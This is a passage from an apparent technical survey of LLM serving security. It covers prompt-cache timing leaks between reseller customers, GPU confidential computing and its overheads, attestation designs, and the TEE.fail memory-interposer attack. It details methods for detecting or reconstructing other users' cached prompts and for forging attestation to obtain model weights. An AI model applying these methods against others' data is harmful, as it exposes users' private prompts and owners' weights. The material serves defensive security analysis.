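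Mirage leaves a simpler gap because it does not delay the first guess. In Yan and Zhang's measurements, a first visitor to a sensitive cached text got a reply in 150 milliseconds, compared with 417 if Mirage delayed every visitor. From the 267-millisecond difference, that visitor can tell that somebody has sent the text before. Mirage can delay the first visitor too, but then the visitor no longer benefits from the cache. Mirage is strongest against the published reconstruction attacks, which need many guesses, and nobody has yet shown reconstruction with listeners.

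#### Keeping the saving inside

In principle, a provider can hide all cache matches between accounts and still benefit from the work they save. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the server simulates how its queue would have moved without those matches and releases every reply on that schedule. The GPU is idle during the skipped work, so the provider saves electricity but can't serve more customers. The proof covers a single server whose answers don't depend on which requests are processed in the same step, a property that the tested version of vLLM lacked.

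Even this adds delay, because the server can't predict exactly how long the skipped work would have taken and must add a safety margin to every step that might contain a match. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a fully loaded server, these margins would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds. They recommend separate salts for customers who need isolation.

### What the large providers do

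An audit published in 2025 found that several providers shared cached prompts among all their customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most have since separated their caches by account or organisation. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organisation share a cache. Cerebras has the same rule, and Microsoft doesn't share caches between Azure subscriptions. Anthropic separates caches by workspace within an organisation, but Sun and colleagues note that the boundary on Amazon's and Google's clouds is the whole organisation.

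Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly in November and December 2025, using one model from each, and found no sign that separate accounts shared a cache at any of them.

Colleagues in one organisation can still test whether one of them has sent a particular prompt. A hospital that uses a single account for all its departments might not want that, but its staff are a much smaller group than all of a provider's customers.

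### When a reseller puts many customers in one account

Many people use these models through a reseller, also called a relay or gateway, which offers models from several providers under one account. The largest, OpenRouter, reports 10 million users. A reseller gives each customer a separate key but usually forwards their requests to the provider under its own key. The provider then treats all these customers as one organisation and lets their requests share a cache.

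When Fahey repeated the tests through OpenRouter, separate customers shared a cache at all three providers. In the cross-account test, every request at Groq reused another account's text, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Fireworks didn't report cached tokens through OpenRouter, but the reply times showed clear evidence of sharing. Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

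Sun and colleagues found the same problem in August 2026 and traced its cause. They used a test with four requests:

1. Alice sends a long random text.
2. Bob sends the same text from another customer account.
3. Alice sends it again, to check that the provider has cached it.
4. Bob sends a different text, to check that the service doesn't report matches for everything.

They ran the test with OpenAI's service through five open-source gateways, programs that companies use to run such a relay. Every gateway reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens, so Bob had read Alice's cache. None of the five assigned customers to separate provider keys by default. On OpenRouter, the team found matches between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models. Those 12 carried about a third of the sample's token volume.

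Providers usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. This minimum offers little protection to users of AI agents, because the public instructions that precede their requests are often longer than that. All 17 sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues examined exceeded 1,024 tokens before any private text began.

Reconstructing text through a reseller is possible but much harder than testing a guess. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive words sent from a second account of their own. Each word was one of four known candidates, which gives 65,536 possible sequences, and the recovery took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per word, they estimate it would take 98,370 requests. Reconstruction also requires a route that reports the exact number of cached tokens, and many report it only in blocks of 128. The researchers found no commercial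 service where they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

Giving each customer a separate provider account would fix the leak, but a large reseller can't get that many. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so separate API keys within one organisation don't help, and it creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share.

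The reseller knows who its customers are, so it could send a different salt for each one. vLLM would enforce the separation, but none of the commercial services that Sun and colleagues tested offers customers an equivalent. OpenAI has a field that influences which server handles a request. When the researchers filled it with a value derived from the customer's identity, matches between customers fell from three out of three to none. But OpenAI provides the field for routing and doesn't promise that it separates customers, and Fahey warns that requests with different values can still reach the same server.

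Customers can protect themselves by giving the reseller a key from their own provider account. In both studies, cache matches between OpenRouter customers disappeared when each used a separate key. A clinic that does this keeps its letters out of the shared cache, but it has to manage an account with each provider and may lose the reseller's prices.

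## Confidential computing on GPUs and what it costs

Separate caches, partitions and virtual machines protect tenants from each other but not from the operator, which can read the tenants' memory. Confidential computing removes this access by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the host's software cannot read or alter. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs with the H100.

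### Whom the customer still trusts

The most detailed outside study of NVIDIA's design is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. It describes an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware and can read all of the host's memory. The attacker can also record or change traffic on PCIe, the bus between the processor and GPU, install different GPU firmware, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

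The design doesn't try to stop an operator from denying service. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who opens the GPU's package in a laboratory and probes the connections inside, though Gu and colleagues think this would probably destroy the chip.

The customer now has to trust both the CPU maker and NVIDIA, as well as all the software inside the protected area. Flaws like the one in vLLM's video decoder are as dangerous there as on an ordinary server, and users can still check whether another user's prompt is cached.

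Confidential computing keeps the cloud company from reading the doctor's letter. But the model's provider chose the software that decrypts the letter, and that software could store a copy or send it elsewhere. To rule this out, the doctor or the hospital would have to check what the software does.

### How the protection reaches the GPU

NVIDIA's design starts with a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor must support. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, this requires an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD processor with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). For AMD they recommend SEV-SNP, a version that also protects against memory tampering. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, encrypts what the machine writes to its private memory, and decrypts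 the data when the machine reads it back. The hypervisor still decides when the machine runs, but it can read only encrypted data from that memory.

The GPU must then start in a trustworthy state. Several small processors manage the chip, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The boot processor starts first. The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, puts the control processor's firmware in ordinary host memory. The host could alter the firmware there, but the boot processor copies it and checks the signature before running it, and an altered copy would fail that check. The boot processor then starts the control processor, which handles the driver's requests, and a security processor starts last.

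Next, the driver and the control processor agree on a secret over the untrusted bus and derive the encryption keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100. The copy engines, which move large amounts of data, have 32, and the control and security processors have six each. Data going to the GPU and data coming back use different keys. The GPU also produces a signed report of its identity and firmware, which a customer can check before sending secrets.

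A firewall on the GPU blocks the host's usual routes for reading GPU memory and settings. Most of the memory becomes a protected region meant for the weights, prompts and KV cache. Once a compute unit has used this region, it can't access memory outside it, so a GPU program can't write its results to the host unencrypted. If the operator gives the GPU to another customer, a reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before anything outside the chip can read it, so the new customer can't recover data left by earlier ones.

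The firewall creates a problem for ordinary transfers. The host can't read the GPU's protected region, and the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The two therefore exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of host memory that both can use and that the operator can read. The doctor's letter would reach the GPU as follows:

1. Software inside the confidential virtual machine encrypts the letter's tokens with a key it shares with the GPU.
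2. It puts the encrypted tokens in the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the protected region.

The summary returns the same way. Both sides count the messages they have encrypted, so they will detect an operator who resends an old message.

All data inside the GPU package is unencrypted, including in the memory stacks next to the processor, so the GPU can compute at full speed. The firewall and the difficulty of opening the package protect the weights there.

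### Tests of the data paths

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read the H100's control settings from the host, going through the entire 16 MB address range 4 bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 of the 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did. NVIDIA has not published what most of these settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones still visible in confidential mode are harmless. They asked the company to explain them.

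The researchers also traced the data that crosses between the virtual machine and the GPU. The data takes six paths, each with its own software, because NVIDIA added encryption to programs it had written for a trusted host. They modified the open parts of the driver to record what it sent, and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor.

| Path | What the operator can still see or do |
|---|---|
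| Commands to the control processor | Read message headers and queue positions, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Small transfers through the control processor | Estimate their size from how long they take |
| Reports of memory faults | See that a fault has occurred |
| Unified memory | Read the queue of set-up commands, and perhaps redirect it |
| Erasing freed memory | Read the erase commands, and forge the signal that they have finished |
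| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown |

The first path is the easiest to observe. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the headers readable, along with a table of the addresses where the messages are stored. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the table by looking for a 4 KB page of host memory that starts with the page's own address. The attacker can then follow the queue and often infer the type of command from its length. Changing the queue positions could make the GPU process commands in the wrong order, but the researchers did not turn this into an attack on a running model.

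Signatures limit what an attacker can do on the other paths. For unified memory, an operator might point the GPU at a forged list of set-up commands, but the security processor should reject commands that lack a valid signature. Erase commands are also signed, but the signal that reports their completion is unprotected because the security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. A forged signal might therefore lead the driver to reuse memory too early. The researchers recommend encrypting these remaining headers, queues and signals, and hiding the differences in timing.

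None of the experiments recovered a prompt or a weight. But weights and prompts travel along the sixth path, the one the researchers could not check because NVIDIA keeps that part of CUDA closed. They saw this code request encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, and had to infer the rest.

A later performance study offers some support for their inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 GiB from a newer GPU to the virtual machine and measured 8.44 GiB passing through the library's decryption function. The software was evidently decrypting most of the data as it arrived. This shows that encryption was on, but it doesn't establish as much as a security review of the closed code would.

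Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA, but their paper records no reply. They noticed one change between driver versions. Older versions used a general key to sign erase commands, while newer ones have two keys for this purpose, one of which is still unused.

### From the H100 to Vera Rubin

The first software for the H100 protected only one GPU per virtual machine, which is too little for the 70-billion-parameter model. In 2025 NVIDIA made Protected PCIe mode generally available for servers with eight GPUs of the H100's generation, Hopper. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to save time. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain.

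When a model runs on four H100s, the GPUs exchange intermediate results for every layer. These can include hidden states, from which researchers have reconstructed prompts. An attacker who tapped the links between the GPUs might therefore recover the doctor's letter in the prompt without reading GPU memory.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts these links in hardware. NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, although B200 support came some time after the chip. A reply in another thread on the forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, describes the encryption as running at or near the link's full speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured a noticeable loss, described below.

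NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to work without the staging buffer. Under a newer standard, the GPU can become part of the confidential virtual machine and access its private memory directly, with encryption built into the PCIe link. The main processor and any switch between it and the GPU must also support the standard. Software support is lagging. Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with NVIDIA's driver version 590, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method only in February 2026. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested in June still lacked it.

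Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU generation, is meant to extend the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that the rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts data on its high-speed links and can prove its state with hardware reports. This would suit the largest models, which don't fit on eight GPUs.

Customers have Vera Rubin racks, but it is less clear whether they can use the rack-wide encryption yet. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and the largest cloud companies took about a month to put their systems into production. NVIDIA said in its announcement that many of the features it described would come on a "when-and-if-available" basis. It named eleven cloud providers that were adopting its confidential computing,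 but did not say on which generation. Its product page lists the rack as available now but doesn't mention confidential computing.

### Chips from other makers

There is much less public evidence about other AI chips. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds of trusted execution environment, and only the H100's covers an accelerator's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on AMD processors, including those that use NVIDIA GPUs, but its protection doesn't extend to AMD's own GPUs.

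VentureBeat contrasts Vera Rubin with Helios, AMD's rack of GPUs, and says that AMD prioritizes open standards for connecting chips. Such standards may or may not include encryption, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a Helios operator can read a customer's weights. The tests of NVIDIA's design don't establish how secure Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips are either, since each has its own firmware, memory and links. A customer who wants to keep the operator out of one of these chips needs evidence specific to that chip.

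### Why small pieces of work cost the most

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave the protected area.

Asad and Grunseid measured these delays on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They ran each test on the same machine with confidential mode on and with it off, changing nothing else. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from reports of small delays, but their paper also reports severe losses in some configurations.

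The first slowdown occurs when GPU programs start, because the processor sends each command to the GPU through an encrypted channel. One submission took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, a submission took about 31 microseconds.

This sounds negligible, but a language model needs many submissions for each token. The researchers built a simplified model with 36 layers and five matrix multiplications per layer. One more multiplication scores the possible next tokens:

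36 × 5 + 1 = 181 submissions

The model generated one token for each of eight requests at a time. Without confidential mode, such a step took 2.64 milliseconds. With it, the step took 6.36 milliseconds, about 2.4 times as long. The 12-microsecond delay explains only part of this, since

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

while the measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per submission. The paper's rule that the cost equals the number of submissions times 12 microseconds therefore gives a lower limit here.

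The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU programs that the processor can start with a single command. With all 181 programs in one graph, the step took 2.50 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.59 in confidential mode, which is 1.04 times as long.

Real inference servers often can't record the whole step as a single graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, the part that draws on earlier tokens, and still makes about 185 submissions per step. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests, it produced 1,772 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 1,179 in confidential mode, a loss of a third. Each step took about 2.3 milliseconds longer, close to the 2.2 milliseconds expected from 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each. With more requests in a batch, each step takes longer, so the same delay is a smaller share of it. The researchers expect the delay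 to add about 15% to step time at the batch sizes common in production.

### How a waiting GPU loses a third of its output

Poor configurations can also lose 30 to 40% because the GPU is idle while the server copies new tokens to host memory after each step. Normally, the GPU computes the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the staging buffer, and the software waits for it to finish before submitting more work.

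On a single B200 running an 8-billion-parameter model in the standard version of SGLang, confidential mode reduced throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64. It also reduced the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%. An operator would need about 64% more GPUs to make up for a 39% loss in throughput.

Software can fix most of this. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, so the rest of the server no longer waits for it, and made two smaller changes. With these changes, the loss for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU was under 1% for up to 32 simultaneous requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The changes were not yet standard in the usual inference servers in June 2026, so an operator who only switches on confidential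 mode may see the high figure.

### What encrypted links add

Running a model on several GPUs adds a second overhead, because the GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other. On four B200s, the speed of large transfers fell by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. Models use an operation in every layer that adds up results from all the GPUs, and its rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but those figures work out to 16%. Very small transfers took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

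The effect on users depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Processing a prompt involves the most traffic, because the model handles all its tokens together. Generating the answer involves little traffic per step, and the GPU's own memory limits the speed. Long answers therefore spread the time spent processing the prompt over more tokens. The table shows single runs of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens.

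| Tokens in each answer | Tokens per second, ordinary | Tokens per second, confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% |

Single runs varied by about two percentage points. The researchers repeated the last case five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and measured losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, and the four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. These repeated tests are the main basis for the paper's headline figure of 1 to 3% for well-configured inference.

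The headline 3% loss is for a workload with long answers. A service that summarises letters has long prompts and short answers, so if the doctor's prompt has 1,600 tokens and the summary 250, the 14% loss is probably a better guide. Such a service could reduce the loss by using no more GPUs per model than it needs.

The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. In one test, pairs of GPUs shared the attention work on each request, and the loss rose from 9% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of 32,000. In another test, with a different model, each GPU did this work alone for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range because longer prompts added computation without adding as much traffic between GPUs.

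Training depends more on these exchanges. Asad and Grunseid report that training steps on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer in confidential mode. One run with 8-bit numbers, which shorten the arithmetic more than the communication, took 24% longer.

### Moving caches and loading models

Confidential mode makes copying between host and GPU much slower. In one test, the speed of copying to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. The best result in confidential mode was about 10 GB per second, because only one processor core at a time encrypts the data for each GPU. Using more threads made copying to the GPU even slower.

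Slower transfers in confidential mode hardly affect an operator who loads a model once and runs it for days. At 3.5 GB per second, each of four GPUs would need 10 seconds to receive its 35 GB share of the weights, compared with 0.7 seconds without confidential mode. The slowdown matters more for a server that moves KV caches to host memory when GPU memory runs short. Retrieving the 3.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token conversation would take at least a third of a second in confidential mode, instead of about 64 milliseconds.

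Confidential mode also prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly. So if one machine processes prompts and another generates answers, as with NVIDIA's Dynamo, the KV cache must pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows such a service, so their figures apply only to models that fit in one server.

Operators also lose some diagnostic tools. NVIDIA disables precise timers and detailed profiling of GPU programs in confidential mode because both can leak information. Some software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of a GPU program, and it picks a slower one when the readings are wrong. Confidential mode hardly affects memory and energy use. It reserves a fixed 700 MB of the more than 180 GB on a B200, and a GPU that spends more time waiting uses less power.

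### What other measurements found

NVIDIA's own figures are in the same range as those for well-configured servers. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a company blog post, advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The post's results for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs show throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, averaging 3.9% over 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98%. NVIDIA used an improved version of SGLang, with the separate worker for copying.

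*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) found higher losses on a rented Google Cloud machine with one H100. The three researchers work at Anonym, which Mozilla owns. Confidential computing reduced throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B at 5 requests per second. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the lower, confidential figures. Measured against the ordinary server, as in the other studies, the losses are 15% and 17.5%.

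Users also waited longer for the reply to begin, by 22% with the smaller model and 28% with the larger. In a separate test with a steadily rising load, the larger model reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode and 1.01 in ordinary mode. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar machines plan for 15 to 25% more capacity and then test their own workload.

Untuned software, rather than hardware, could explain much of the difference between the H100 and Blackwell results. The losses Wang and colleagues measured fall between those that Asad and Grunseid measured on one B200 with standard and with improved software. Wang and colleagues did not look for the cause of the delay, and a single H100 has no encrypted NVLink traffic. Settling the question would require running the same model and server software on both generations.

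Independent measurements of Blackwell are also scarce. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found earlier public results only for Hopper, almost all with a single GPU, when the confidential computing company Tinfoil prepared its own tests. The Blackwell figures here come from NVIDIA and companies that sell services based on its technology. An operator can check them by comparing two runs of its usual workload on one server.

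## Attestation and the attacks on it

Confidential computing protects a customer only if the operator has switched it on, and the customer can't tell from outside whether it is on. A dishonest operator could run an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential and read everything in it. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The hardware signs a report identifying the device and the software running on it, and the customer checks the report before sending any weights or prompts.

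### How a machine proves what it is running

The proof starts from a secret that the manufacturer builds into each processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server processors. The secret is a 256-bit number stored in fuses, tiny links on the chip that a burst of high voltage changes permanently. A security processor on the same chip derives a signing key from the number, and AMD issues a certificate for that key. Anyone with the certificate can check that a signature came from a genuine AMD chip.

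When a confidential virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes the virtual machine's memory. The result is called a measurement, and any change to the software changes it. The signed report contains the measurement, the virtual machine's configuration and the processor's firmware version. It also has a field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with its own data, such as an encryption key.

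The firmware version matters because an operator might load an old version with a known flaw and pretend to run the latest one. To prevent this, AMD made the signing key depend on the version. The chip starts from the root secret, which belongs to version 255, and hashes its way down:

secret for version v − 1 = hash(secret for version v)

Firmware version 10 receives only the secret for version 10. It can hash that secret to get the one for version 9, but it can't calculate the one for version 11, because that would require reversing the hash. Old firmware therefore can't produce a report with a newer version's signature.

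### A model owner in someone else's data centre

Suppose a company wants to run its 70-billion-parameter model in a hospital's data centre without letting the hospital copy the weights. It delivers the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a key server. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the exchange that follows, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a temporary key that protects the reply:

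1. The hospital starts a confidential virtual machine with the agreed software. This software fetches the encrypted weights and creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting.
2. The virtual machine sends the key server signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The processor's report includes the temporary public key.
3. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those the model's owner has approved. It may pass the GPU's report to a service run by NVIDIA.
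4. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the key and uses it to unlock the weights in protected memory.

All these messages cross the hospital's network, but its administrators can't read the key inside them. If they change the software so that it copies the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the key server won't release the key.

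How much protection attestation provides depends partly on where the key server runs. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the key-release rules and give themselves access. The cloud company could also bypass the rules. A server on the owner's premises avoids both problems, but the owner has to build it, secure it and check attestation reports correctly. A third option is to run the key server in a protected area that the key never leaves. Some protected virtual machines have no lasting private storage, so the key server may have to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

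The owner must also withdraw approval from old software. If an approved version turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key with a valid report and then exploit the flaw.

### A user sending a prompt

For the doctor's letter, the user's device does the checking:

1. The device asks the service for a report.
2. The confidential virtual machine returns one that includes its public key.
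3. The device checks the signatures and looks up the measurement in a list of approved software.
4. It encrypts the letter with the public key, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
5. The virtual machine encrypts the summary before sending it back.

With an ordinary encrypted web connection, the letter becomes readable at the provider's front end. Here the provider's other machines only pass on ciphertext.

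An attestation report has to include the server's public key to protect against relay attacks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses these attacks, in which an attacker obtains a genuine report from a genuine machine and presents it in its own connection with the user. A report that contains only a random number from the user gives weak protection, because the attacker can forward that number to the genuine machine. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker would need the matching private key to use the report.

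The doctor's device can compare two hashes, but nobody can tell from a hash what the software does. To find out, people have to publish and read the software behind each approved measurement.

### Services designed to exclude their operator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the program in the protected area contain no secrets. It is a general loader that receives a model and a prompt, runs the model on the prompt and returns the result. The model's owner, the cloud company and the users can therefore all inspect its source code. Whoever compiles the program could still add hidden code, so each party compiles the same source and compares its result with the published program. This works only if every step of the build gives identical output each time. Otherwise, the parties have to analyse the finished program or rely on one that an independent group has built and checked.

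For AI accelerators that have no confidential mode of their own, the paper proposes two ways to extend the processor's protected area to the accelerator. The hardware can allow only the protected program to reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for it. Alternatively, the protected area can be a whole virtual machine that includes the accelerator, but it then also contains an entire operating system, which gives an attacker more code to target. In both cases the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider either approach fully secure. The accelerator must also be able to isolate its own memory and switch off its debugging functions.

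NVIDIA's reference architecture is for companies that want to run someone else's model on their own machines. It uses Kata Containers to place each Kubernetes pod in a confidential virtual machine. The platform's operator keeps the service running but never gets the model's keys, and the model's provider approves the software but has no access to the customer's stored data. A separate key-release authority controls the keys, which makes its administrators an attractive target.

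Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled requests from iPhones and other Apple devices since 2024, at first only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced an extension to Google's cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published by Apple, lists the hardware as NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation and are already in use for the service.

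Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It includes the firmware and the host's operating system in the software that it promises to open to inspection, whereas the usual design simply treats the host as hostile. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes further measures:

- A separate process reads the incoming network data first, and the service regularly restarts the inference software that requests share.
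- The keys that the reports vouch for are in a confidential virtual machine of their own, which receives no outside input. A flaw like the one in vLLM's video decoder would not give an attacker these keys directly.
- Apple keeps a public-style ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to which it can add entries but from which it can't quietly remove any.
- Components that could leak user data need proof from at least two independent manufacturers.

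Apple also designed the service so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a machine the attacker controls. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised this idea as new to machine learning, but pointed out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The version on Google's cloud partly answers that criticism because Intel, NVIDIA and Google now vouch for the hardware, though Apple still decides which software its devices trust.

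| Design | In use | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | A design paper | All source code, if builders follow the proposal |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | A blueprint for other companies' products | Whatever the parties agree on |
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | Since 2024 | Published research tools, including a virtual copy of the system |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud | Since 2026, with protections phased in during a summer preview | Apple promised all the compiled programs and access to live research machines |

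With *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple opened the virtual research environment to anyone who wants to test the company's claims. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined management's statements about how Apple prepares the machines, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026. Ordinary users can't do this work, but one researcher who finds a discrepancy can warn everyone.

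Google says its comparable service, Private AI Compute, runs on its own TPU chips and relies on an AMD-based protected area to encrypt memory and isolate it from the host. Attacks on AMD's technology may therefore affect this service too.

### What an approved measurement leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, stresses that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but that the code may still be wrong. The measurement describes the virtual machine as it started, so if an attacker later takes over the inference server through a malicious video, the measurement stays the same and the service still passes every check.

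The report also stays valid even if the approved program copies the doctor's letter to an outside log. NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against such logging, a malicious program from the model's provider, or a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority.

In its guidance, NVIDIA says the parties don't have to show each other all their code. They can agree on signed programs, permitted network connections and logging rules, although NVIDIA acknowledges that regulated data may need a source review or an outside audit. Medical letters would be such a case. A hospital that skips the review knows that the provider is running the program it named, but has to trust the provider about what the program does.

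### TEE.fail

All these designs assume that nobody can forge a report. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could forge one by attacking the memory of current Intel and AMD servers.

The attackers put a device called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot, where it copies the traffic to and from the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attackers built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. Nobody had previously done this with DDR5, the memory in current servers.

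The processor encrypts protected data before writing it to memory, but in a way that depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times. An attacker watching the bus can therefore recognise repeated data, even though they can't decrypt it.

#### Extracting the signing key

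The researchers targeted a small Intel program that certifies the keys used for signing reports. Both of Intel's technologies for protected areas, TDX and the older SGX, depend on this program. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before it enables TDX, but the interposer could record only one channel of one module. The researchers therefore worked out which addresses belong to which module, then changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted was stored on the module they were recording. They also flushed the processor's caches to force the data out to memory, and controlled the program's progress so that they knew what each recording showed.

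To sign a message, the program chooses a new secret number, k, and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. For speed, it takes k a few bits at a time and looks up each group in a table of precomputed values. With 4-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries. Each time the program used an entry, they matched the ciphertext on the bus to the dictionary and learned a few more bits of k.

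In ECDSA, the usual signature scheme of this type, anyone who knows k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

private key = (s × k − h) ÷ r

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. The attacker knows all of these. The attack therefore needed only one signing operation, on a machine that Intel's status check rated fully up to date.

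#### Borrowing a GPU's report

With the stolen key, the team could sign reports for software running unprotected on any computer. An AI service also needs a report from its GPU, so the researchers obtained a genuine one from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. It passed because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. Normally, trusted software in the virtual machine sets up the connection to the GPU and can verify it, but if the processor's report is forged, that software can no longer be relied on.

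They demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in confidential virtual machines. A program for hosting notebooks and a front end for a language model both ran without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's check.

The hospital in the earlier example could use the same method against the model's owner. It would buy an Intel server, extract the signing key, and then use an unprotected computer to request the weights' key from the key server. The key server would receive valid signatures and approved measurements, so it would release the key. The hospital could then decrypt all 140 GB of weights, even though the interposer is never connected to the GPU's memory.

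Replacing Intel's signing program would not solve the problem, because the interposer can also steal an application's own keys. The researchers stole one from a program on Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. AMD's newest server processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops software from carrying out this type of attack. A device on the bus can still read the ciphertext, and the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

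#### WireTap and Battering RAM

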